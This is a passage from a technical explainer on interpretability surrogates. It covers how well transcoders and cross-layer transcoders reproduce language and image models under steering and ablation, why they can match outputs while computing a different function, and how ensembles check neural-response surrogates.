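When transcoders replace parts of an image generator, what is lost can be seen in the pictures. *DifFRACT* applies transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. In its early blocks, the model has separate MLPs for the image and the text prompt. *DifFRACT* replaces both in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 MLPs in all, and leaves the remaining 41 blocks unchanged. It adds no error corrections, so mistakes can build up across blocks and steps.

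They compared the two models' final latents, the arrays of numbers that a decoder turns into pictures, on 512 prompts. The latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 and a mean squared error of 0.48. For two latents of equal length, a cosine of 0.78 means that their difference is about two-thirds as long as either one.

The pictures looked more alike than one would expect from these numbers. In ten examples, the replacement kept the overall composition, the placement of objects, their broad outlines and the style. It mainly lost or changed fine details such as textures, small objects and sharp edges. The replacement might therefore be accurate enough for studying where the model places an object, but studying texture would require the original. This comparison rests on the researchers' own description of the ten pairs of pictures, without the blind ratings they used for their steering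 experiments.

The average error of each transcoder also depends heavily on the data used to measure it. At the end of training, the normalized error was 0.04 to 0.30 for the image MLPs and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text MLPs. *DifFRACT* attributes the lower text errors to simpler processing in those MLPs. But the system pads every prompt to 512 positions, and most of the text training data come from this padding. The low average may therefore mostly reflect accuracy on padding, and the error on actual words could be higher.

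With the stored errors added back, the local replacement model reproduced the original almost exactly, apart from rounding errors. The mean squared error in the final latent was about 0.00008 when the researchers replaced only the last of the four steps, and 0.025, roughly 300 times as large, when they replaced only the first. The error was larger in the second case because the original model's three later steps amplified the rounding errors.

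## Does the replacement react to steering and ablation as the language model does?

In the layer after a perturbation, the local replacement model responds similarly to the language model, but their responses diverge over later layers. The replacement can usually show which groups of features matter for an answer and whether suppressing them makes that answer less likely. It is much worse at predicting how strongly a particular feature will change several layers later.

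### Comparing the two responses

On an unperturbed prompt, the error nodes make the two models match exactly, so a test has to compare how they respond to a perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to 18L and its local replacement model at a single token position, then compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations at every later layer. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so the test doesn't measure any mismatch that changes in attention would cause. Features that were inactive on the prompt could become active.

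Let d be the change in the original model and d̂ the change in the local replacement model. Let c be the cosine similarity between them and r the length of d̂ divided by the length of d. The squared error, normalized by the size of the original's change, is then

‖d̂ − d‖² / ‖d‖² = 1 + r² − 2rc.

A surrogate that predicted no change would have an error of 1. If c is 0.8 and d̂ is as long as d, the error is 0.4. If c is 0.8 but d̂ is three times as long as d, the error is 5.2, far worse than predicting no change.

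The researchers used the three kinds of perturbation described earlier: random directions, encoder vectors and changes to a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last kind the closest to natural activity, but even it is artificial, because ordinarily changing a prompt would rarely alter only one feature in a layer.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. These averages fit the case above in which the two changes are equally long. For the CLT with 10 million features, the similarity in the next layer was around 0.6 to 0.8 across perturbations. The same CLT reconstructed ordinary MLP outputs with a normalized error of only 11.5%. This contrast suggests that predicting a change is considerably harder than reproducing an output, although the two errors measure different things.

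As the discrepancies compounded over later layers, the direction of the response gradually became less accurate, while its magnitude could become extremely inaccurate. CLTs with more features did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on magnitude, although they reconstructed ordinary activations better and matched the original model's top token more often. A researcher who chose a CLT by its score on natural text would therefore pick one that is no better, and possibly worse, at predicting the effects of interventions.

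PLTs had cosine similarities close to the CLT's. Their normalized error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLT replacement it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT's advantage over longer distances may come from its cross-layer connections, which allow shorter paths through the replacement.

### What the frozen parts leave out

The mismatch in a single layer has a simple form. If e(x) = MLP(x) − ŷ(x) is the transcoder's error and a perturbation moves the MLP's input from x to x + δ, subtracting the replacement's change from the original's gives

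[MLP(x + δ) − MLP(x)] − [ŷ(x + δ) − ŷ(x)] = e(x + δ) − e(x).

The mismatch is therefore exactly the amount by which the transcoder's error has moved.

Even when a transcoder's held-out error is low, a perturbation can change that error by a large amount relative to the change in the MLP's output. Suppose the MLP's output has length 10 and the transcoder's error has length 3, which is 9% of the squared length. If the perturbation changes the output by a vector of length 2, then changing the error by a vector of length 1.3, less than half the error's original length, gives a normalized error of about 0.4 (1.3²/2²).

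There is evidence that such errors change with the input. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector. That part of the error would change with the activation, unlike a constant error node. The proportion may differ for transcoders, which predict MLP outputs rather than reconstruct activations.

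Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the large errors in magnitude have a different cause, the frozen normalization denominators. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and adding a perturbation of the same length at right angles to it increases that length to about 14.1. The original model's denominator grows in proportion, but the local replacement model still divides by the old one. Its next layer therefore receives an input that points in the right direction but is 1.41 times as long as it should be.

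The excess can compound across layers. If each layer of the replacement added 30% to the perturbation it received, ten layers would multiply the perturbation by almost 14. In the original model, normalization limits the length of every layer's input, so the layers' contributions can't keep growing in proportion to the perturbation. This would explain why the replacement predicts magnitudes less accurately than directions.

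The frozen denominators don't fully explain why larger dictionaries have worse magnitudes, since they are frozen for every dictionary size. A larger dictionary may also leave less of each layer's output in the error nodes, which can't respond to the perturbation, so more of the replacement can amplify it. Researchers could test the effect of the denominators by freezing them in the original model too, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the attention patterns. If the magnitudes then agreed, the denominators would be responsible for the mismatch.

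### Predicting the effects of ablation

The replacement is better at predicting which effects will be strong. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the attribution graph and recorded how the features downstream of it changed in the original model. They divided each change by the feature's initial activation and compared the absolute value of the result with the graph's influence score, which sums the strengths of all paths between the two features. The Spearman (rank) correlation was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a high influence score but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

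When each feature was ablated, its total influence in the graph predicted the size of the change in the model's output better than its direct connection to the output did. Both predicted the change better than the feature's activation did. The longer paths in the graph therefore contain useful information about the original model.

A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with the poor magnitudes in the perturbation test, because the ranks would be the same even if every predicted effect were ten times too large. The ranking also ignores signs, so a pair of features would still count as a match if the graph showed one exciting the other but the real effect was strong suppression. The correlation accounts for about half the variation in the ranks, which is useful for choosing features to investigate but not enough to predict the result of a particular ablation.

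Some of the agreement is also almost guaranteed. In these experiments, the researchers calculated the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and held them fixed, so the effects could spread to other MLPs only after the last layer in the range. Only residual connections and attention layers lie between the altered outputs and the next feature's encoder. These steps are linear when attention patterns are frozen, and the researchers calculated the graph's edges from the same steps.

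Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which makes a token more likely. If a researcher suppresses A, the fall in B follows almost entirely from how the edge from A to B was calculated. B is certain to fall if the altered range of layers ends at the layer where B reads its input. The fall in C is evidence that the replacement matches the language model, because it requires the original MLP to respond to the altered input as B's decoder predicts. The 0.72 combines effects at many distances, including some that were almost certain to agree and others that might not have.

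### Why coarse interventions can succeed

In many published interventions, researchers change a whole group of related features and check only whether other groups become more or less active. For example, the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and another for the sum's approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. This weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

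The graph correctly separated the two pathways and predicted which parts of the computation would change. The new last digit seems to make sense, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. This simple reading of the graph therefore couldn't reliably predict the last digit.

Grouping features helps because errors in their individual predicted effects partly cancel. Suppose ablating a feature is predicted to lower an output by 1, and the true effect differs from this by an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. For one feature, the effect has the predicted sign 84% of the time. For six features together, the predicted effect is 6 and the error's standard deviation is √6, or about 2.4, so the sign is right more than 99% of the time. If the errors all go in the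 same direction, they don't cancel.

The researchers also have some freedom in choosing the intervention. They typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. They adjust the strength too. In a prompt where 18L has to complete an acronym with "DAG", reversing the sign of the one feature in the group "say _A" had only a minor effect, but a factor of −5 had a clear effect. The group "say D_" contains six features, so the same factor produces a larger total change.

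Such strong factors may be necessary because a feature captures only part of a mechanism. If a feature carries 40% of a signal, setting it to zero removes only that 40%. Canceling the whole signal requires setting the feature to −1.5 times its original activation. No prompt can produce a negative activation, so an intervention strong enough to reveal the mechanism may also put the original model in an unnatural state.

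### When the original model is in an unnatural state

Even moderate interventions can create activations that the original model would not normally produce. Suppose its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that similar swaps eventually leave the natural region for almost any shape that region could have.

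They also measured the problem in real models for three common methods. One adds the average difference between two classes of activations, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third swaps part of one activation for the corresponding part of another. With every method, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from one another. Replacing activations with reconstructions involves no steering, so even an attempt to copy an activation can take the model off-distribution.

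An unnatural activation is harmless for many purposes if it differs from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. It is more serious if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In their example, one unit computes

ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4).

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the class A mean minus the class B mean to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network output class A. The intervention therefore produces the expected answer through a unit that contributes nothing to that answer on natural inputs.

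A transcoder trained on these natural activations could not learn what the unit does, because the unit's output would always be zero. The transcoder would then respond differently from the original network under the intervention, even if it described the natural computation perfectly.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how well researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. Liu and Chen could determine exactly which interventions depended on the pathways by switching them off. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and a successful intervention made it choose the other pronoun.

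The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor warning that a success had come through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the chance that it would rate such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes through planted pathways were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

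Liu and Chen used a better test, which measured effects after the intervention. They forced every later MLP neuron to stay within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much support for the answer disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway took individual neurons outside their ranges. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

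Searching for an effective intervention made the problem worse. In models with planted pathways that took neurons out of range, the researchers used gradient descent to find a direction in the activations that would change the pronoun. Between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on the planted pathways. As with optimizing an image on a digital twin, the search could use anything that raised its score, including pathways that natural inputs never use.

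Hidden pathways may be less common in ordinary models. In the four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. These interventions included steering by up to five times the average difference between classes. However, when a search in Qwen2.5-7B had to avoid the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on a subject–verb agreement task showed signs of depending on out-of-range neurons.

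This evidence excludes only hidden pathways that take individual neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of those cases, but at most 2.6% of the cases that used unnatural combinations. The experiments also used short template sentences and did not test transcoder features, so they don't show how often steering those features creates the problem.

### Sparse-autoencoder errors and random noise

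An earlier debate shows that the choice of comparison matters. In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Some researchers took this as a sign that the reconstruction errors were pathological, meaning they disturbed the model far more than their size would suggest.

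Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random directions. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If later layers responded to only 50 of those dimensions, only about 6.5% of a random perturbation's squared length would fall in them, and the perturbation would seem harmless because most of it had no effect.

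Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried more realistic perturbations of the same length. One was the difference between two real activations from other text, and another was the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Their effects on the model's predictions were generally closer to the effect of the autoencoder's errors. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the comparison varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

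The autoencoder's errors therefore no longer look exceptionally harmful, but they still disturb the model about as much as a realistic change in its activations. Researchers who test a replacement only with evenly spread random noise may underestimate how much its own errors disturb the model.

An error that does little at its normal size can also become harmful when a researcher amplifies it. Lee and Heimersheim tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions. When they lengthened the errors without changing their direction, the predictions changed little up to a length of about 50, then changed sharply. The average distance between two real activations was about 82, so the sharp change began within the normal range of distances. Researchers therefore can't predict the effects of strong steering just by scaling up results from weak steering.

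### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When the replacement and the language model respond differently to steering, the replacement may be wrong about the model's natural computation, steering may have put the model in an unnatural state, or both. Comparing only their final outputs can't distinguish these cases.

Researchers can first check each transcoder separately. They run the perturbed original model, give each transcoder the input that the corresponding MLP receives, and compare the transcoder's output with the MLP's. Errors can't build up between layers in this test. If the transcoders are accurate on these inputs but the local replacement model still responds differently from the original, the likely causes are errors compounding across layers or the frozen parts. Freezing the same parts in both models would help separate these two causes.

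If a transcoder is inaccurate on the perturbed inputs, the next step is to test it on more natural ones. Instead of multiplying a feature by −5, a researcher could run the model on "The keys near the cabinet" and replace an activation with one from a closely matched prompt, such as "The key near the cabinet". A large error on the resulting activations would suggest a fault in the transcoder. If the error is small there and grows with the strength of steering, the unnatural activations that steering produces are a more likely cause. The swap is not perfectly natural either, because the rest of the model still has activations from the original prompt.

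Liu and Chen's test separately checks the original language model by forcing later neurons to stay within their natural ranges. If the model's response then disappears, the response probably depended on unusual activity. A response that survives is less conclusive, because the test often misses unnatural combinations of neuron activity. The restriction can also make later layers compensate, which may distort the result.

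How to count a mismatch depends on the surrogate's purpose. If a developer wants to predict what steering will do to a deployed model, a wrong prediction is a failure of the surrogate whatever the cause, because the developer will use the model in that unnatural state. If a researcher wants to explain how the model answers ordinary prompts, a mismatch caused by a hidden pathway is weak evidence against the explanation. Agreement is equally weak evidence for the explanation if the original model reached the predicted answer through such a pathway.

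## How can a transcoder match every activation and still compute a different function?

Many functions can fit a transcoder's training data equally well, and the penalty on active features affects which one the transcoder learns. If a different function reproduces the outputs with fewer active features than the original computation would need, training favours that function.

Nobody knows the computation inside a large language model well enough to prove that a transcoder has matched every activation there while computing a different function, so researchers have built small networks whose computation they know exactly and trained transcoders on them.

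### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

In the training data, each x_i was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on these data easily found the same units. Olah then made a fixed share of the training inputs identical copies of one point,

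p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

The transcoder now also learned what he calls a datapoint feature, which adds

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

to the output. This feature activates on p and outputs p. The answer is correct, because p contains no negative numbers, but the original network has no unit for p and treats it like any other input. Language models probably do memorize some texts, and a datapoint feature would be an accurate description of that. Here the transcoder memorized something that the original had not.

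Datapoint features of this kind form only when the training data repeats a point and training rewards sparsity. The datapoint feature handles p alone, whereas the ordinary solution needs three active features. Using one feature lowers the sparsity penalty each time p appears, so more repetition gives the datapoint feature a greater advantage. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. One formed even when p made up only 5% of the data.

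Suppose that λ = 1, b = 2, and no other feature is active near p. At p, p · x is 3, so the feature outputs exactly p. If a researcher lowers the second number from 1 to 0.9, the correct output is (1, 0.9, 1, 0, …), but the feature produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), because changing one number in the transcoder's input alters all three in its output. Held-out data from the same source would not reveal this fault, because they would contain many exact copies of p and few inputs close to it.

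### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. For the three nonzero numbers in p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. In the example above, the datapoint feature's Jacobian has a one in every position. The outputs are identical at p, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.58.

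Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the squared difference between the matrices,

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²,

where T is the transcoder. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive, but there is a cheaper equivalent. If M is the difference between the two matrices and v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Mv‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of M. Training can therefore compare the two layers' slopes in one random direction at a time.

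In the absolute-value model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three numbers in p were still slightly wrong, since each also responded a little to other inputs.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes but add little to the sparsity penalty because they are barely active. Olah reduced this problem with a sparsity penalty that is closer to counting active features than to summing their activations.

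Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Language models are thought to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. If one active feature is spread over 10 neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for the other features those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten directions would reproduce side effects of this sharing. Olah asks readers to have low confidence in all the note's claims and to treat them like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

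Olah also gives a reason to expect only limited differences between a transcoder and the original. Each transcoder has to produce the correct output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same contents in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom, because its features can write the output of a later layer directly, without using what the layers in between compute.

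### A computation that loses its second step

Georg Lange and three co-authors show how a CLT can use this freedom in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

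e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could tell exactly which values each transcoder feature read and wrote.

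The transcoders were trained on all 16 possible inputs. With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four activated on cases where one of the XORs was false. In the PLT, by contrast, the second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

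An attribution graph of this CLT would show the inputs determining the answer in one step, which leaves out half of the computation. The graph would still have completeness and replacement scores of 1, the highest possible, because the reconstruction is perfect and the error nodes would be zero.

The practical consequences are easiest to see in a simplified version of the lookup, built here for illustration rather than taken from the trained CLT. It computes the final answer directly from the inputs as the sum of four features, one for each choice of signs:

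ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3).

When both pairs differ, one of these features equals 4 − 3 = 1 and the others are zero. When at most one pair differs, the largest sum before subtracting 3 is 2, so all four are zero. The lookup therefore agrees with the original on all 16 inputs, but not on every other test:

| Test | Original | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 inputs of +1 and −1 | Correct | Correct |
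| (1.1, −0.8, 0.9, −1.2) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) with e set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the input (2, −1, 1, 1), e is 2 and the other three intermediate values are zero, so the original gives 2 − 1 = 1. The lookup's largest feature is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. The last test ablates e, one of the two values the original needs, so the original's output falls to zero. The lookup does not use e, so its output does not change. A researcher who used the lookup to predict the effect of the ablation would conclude that e plays no part in the answer.

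The second row shows that an unfamiliar input may not expose the difference. The two versions give identical outputs for any values close to an input that makes the expression true, and their slopes from the inputs to the final answer match there too. Only the second layer's own slopes differ. Raising e raises i by the same amount in the original but has no effect on i in the lookup.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

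For an input that makes the expression true, a faithful replacement activates three features, such as e, g and i. The shortcut activates only one, which writes all three values. Both reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so a penalty on active features favours the shortcut.

The shortcut requires more features in total as the task grows. If the network had to check ten pairs instead of two, a faithful replacement would need 21 features, 11 of them active when all the pairs differ. A lookup would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features, one for each combination, but only one would be active. The penalty applies to feature activity, not dictionary size, so it would still favour the lookup as long as the dictionary had room. With many more inputs, the dictionary would be too small, and Lange and his co-authors acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in real language models.

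In some CLTs, training keeps a fixed number of features active, and a feature counts as one however many layers it writes to. Others use a penalty that also depends on the size of each feature's decoder vectors, but writing to more layers still adds little to it. The penalty usually joins a feature's vectors for all the layers into one long vector and takes its length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined vector has length √16 = 4. Sixteen separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 16.

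The recipe often also multiplies the feature's activation by this length and applies tanh, which levels off at 1. If the product is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is tanh(2), or about 0.96. Writing equally strongly to four layers doubles the product and raises the penalty to tanh(4), or about 1.00. Using three more single-layer features instead would add about 2.9 to the penalty.

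Lange and his co-authors suggest summing the lengths for separate layers to increase the penalty for writing to many layers, but they had not tested this. A reader who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how many features were active in each layer. The report is informal, but it suggests that how length is measured may not be the main cause. Even with separate lengths, the tanh would penalize an extra decoder less than an extra active feature.

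### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If CLTs in real models take such shortcuts, they should use early features more than PLTs do. Lange's team tested this in GPT-2 Small by training both kinds of transcoder with 10,000 features per layer on 100 million tokens. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs, which the team also trained jointly across layers, had similar numbers in every layer.

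They found the same tendency in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With PLTs, each layer contributed a similar amount to the most likely next token. With a CLT, nearly all the contributions came from features in the first two layers. However, different groups trained the PLTs and the CLT, so other differences in training might explain part of the contrast.

Neither result proves that the CLTs skip computation. CLTs are designed to use one early feature for a signal that several layers amplify, and a CLT that did this correctly would also have more active features in early layers and fewer in later ones. Researchers would have to interrupt the signal between layers in the original model to distinguish the two explanations. The interruption should leave amplification largely intact but break a computation that depends on an intermediate result.

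The evidence from a larger model is more mixed. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely among the layers. The third layer received 13.8 active features on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues consider the early surplus consistent with the Lange team's explanation. But the average peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, near the layers that were hardest to reconstruct, so features were not concentrated in the first layer as they were in GPT-2.

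The flexible CLT had an average replacement score of 0.62, compared with 0.58 for a CLT restricted to 10 active features in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the increase to better reconstruction. But as in the Boolean network, a CLT can also skip steps and still score high.

The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation of a particular behaviour. Lange's team examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. In the PLT's graph, some features promote words related to selling and others promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

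The team could not find a counterpart to these verb features in the CLT's graph, which mainly connected the answer to features in the first two layers. In the PLT's account, the model uses general grammar and adds a correction for the memorized text, whereas in the CLT's account it looks up the memorized answer. The steering results favour the PLT's account because they show that the original model responds to these features outside the licence. They do not prove that the model relies on the features to complete the licence, and the researchers accept that the CLT's account could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLT.

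Addition raises the same issue. In a 2025 report on circuit tracing by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that transcoders represent addition with features for particular combinations of numbers. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. A transcoder could give the right sum for every pair it was trained on without representing the helix.

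### Comparing features with the original's neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested a transcoder on a natural-language model whose units were known. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, giving it as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit of 8, so it could have copied the layer exactly.

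The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01, but this did not mean that it had recovered the layer's neurons. When the researchers matched each real neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Rarely active neurons may explain part of the gap, because they count as much as any other neuron in this average but have little effect on the reconstruction error.

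Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison in ordinary language models. They identified transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-matching features alone gave the same similarity, while the rest gave only about 0.05. Some mismatch is expected if neurons are shared between features, as Olah argues, so these numbers do not measure how much of the transcoder is wrong.

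The features also depend on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting weights. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those 22,000 also matched neurons. Most of the dictionary is therefore underspecified, in the same sense as the earlier predictors with equally good held-out scores. Some of the unmatched features may still describe the original's computation, but we can't tell which ones from a good reconstruction.

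They also looked briefly at two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the computations of neurons in several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

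### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs always agree?

In the online discussion of the Boolean model, one reader said that unfaithfulness mattered to him only when it led to wrong predictions about behaviour off the training distribution. He suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether it failed and whether the PLT did better. Lange agreed that this would be interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two programs might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their answers would always match, but a description of how one program works would be wrong for the other.

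Lange also claimed that a one-layer CLT could reconstruct the outputs perfectly "always and everywhere" and still be unfaithful, because the real circuit has two steps. For the Boolean network, the claim of perfect reconstruction is slightly too strong if the inputs can be any real numbers. A ReLU feature changes slope along an entire straight boundary, whereas the original network changes slope at a − b = 2 only when c and d differ by less than 1. A finite number of one-layer features can't copy that exactly. But enough of them could make the error arbitrarily small over any limited range of inputs, so tests on new inputs might never detect the missing step.

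The two positions are closer if off-distribution tests include changes to a model's internal state. Suppose the original model computes m = x + y and then outputs 2m, while the surrogate computes 2x + 2y. They agree for every x and y. If a researcher sets m to zero, the original outputs 0, but the surrogate has no m and predicts no change. The surrogate can therefore replace the original for predicting outputs at new values of x and y, but even someone who cares only about correct predictions has reason to reject it for planning ablations.

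*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticizes interpretability research for treating two mechanisms as equally faithful whenever they give the same output in tests. But it accepts that interventions provide a partly independent check, because researchers measure their effects in the original model. This check would work in the Boolean case, because the lookup predicts that removing e will have no effect, while the original's answer changes from true to false. However, someone would have to think of intervening on e, which is not a step in the lookup's explanation.

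## What makes a surrogate's answer on an artificial input more trustworthy?

A surrogate's answer on an artificial input is most trustworthy when researchers have measured the target's response to similar inputs. Recording from neurons is expensive, so researchers also compare several surrogates, keep the search close to natural data, or change how they train the surrogate. These methods can prevent large errors, but on their own they add no information about how the target responds to inputs missing from the natural data.

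### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of surrogates trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Researchers average their predictions and treat a wide spread as a warning, because the members can disagree where natural data don't determine the answer.

Five surrogates from the earlier two-variable family, ŷ = x1 + a(x2 − x1), have a equal to −1.5, −0.5, 0, 1 and 2. Each has a held-out R² of at least 0.96, and they all predict 2 for the natural input (2, 2). For the ablated input (0, 2), they predict −3, −1, 0, 2 and 4. The standard deviation of these predictions is 2.7, which is a reason not to rely on any one surrogate. Their average, 0.4, is close to the true output of 0.

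Averaging the predictions of several networks can also improve accuracy on natural images, because each network overfits differently. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) passed images through a pretrained ResNet-50 and then through an ensemble of small convolutional networks. After correction for noise, this model explained about 60% of the variance in macaque V4 responses, compared with about 40% for standard models. The ensemble was one of four improvements, so it accounts for only part of the gain.

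An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Write member m's prediction as

f̂_m(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_m(x),

where b is the shared error and the individual errors e_m are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average of M members has a mean squared error of b² + s²/M, but the spread depends only on s. If b is 2, s is 0.5 and M is 5, the typical error is about 2.0 and the spread only about 0.5. Adding members shrinks s²/M and leaves b² as it was. The bias toward fine detail that Kasagi and colleagues suspected in their convolutional twins of mouse cortex would probably affect every convolutional member of an ensemble.

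Searching on the ensemble's average prediction also makes disagreement between its members a less reliable warning, since a high average is easiest to reach where the members all overestimate. Researchers can subtract the spread of the predictions from the average before choosing. An image with an average prediction of 5 and a spread of 1.5 then scores 3.5, and ranks below one with an average of 4 and a spread of 0.3, which scores 3.7. Using an ensemble takes several times as much computation as using one network, and subtracting the spread still does not penalize an error that all the members share.

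### A second model that took no part in the search

A more demanding check is to score the optimized input with a surrogate that had no influence on the search. Suppose the two models' errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r. If selection makes the first model's prediction too high by d on average, it makes the second model's too high by rd, so the second prediction is lower than the first by (1 − r)d on average.

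When a researcher screened 1,000 images with the twin in the earlier example, the highest prediction averaged 3.62 and the neuron's response averaged 2.90, so the excess, d, was 0.72. An evaluator with r = 0.5 would predict 3.26, removing only half of the excess. An evaluator with r = 1 would predict 3.62 and remove none of it.

Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, compared evaluators that shared the architecture of the model guiding the image search with evaluators that did not. They used two kinds of surrogate for the same 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. The "Gaussian" model takes features from a pretrained, adversarially robust ResNet-50 and reads them at a fixed position for each neuron. The "Attention" model learned its features from the neural recordings alone, and the position it reads from can change with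 the image. They trained two separate ensembles of five networks for each kind, so that one could guide the search and the other could score the result.

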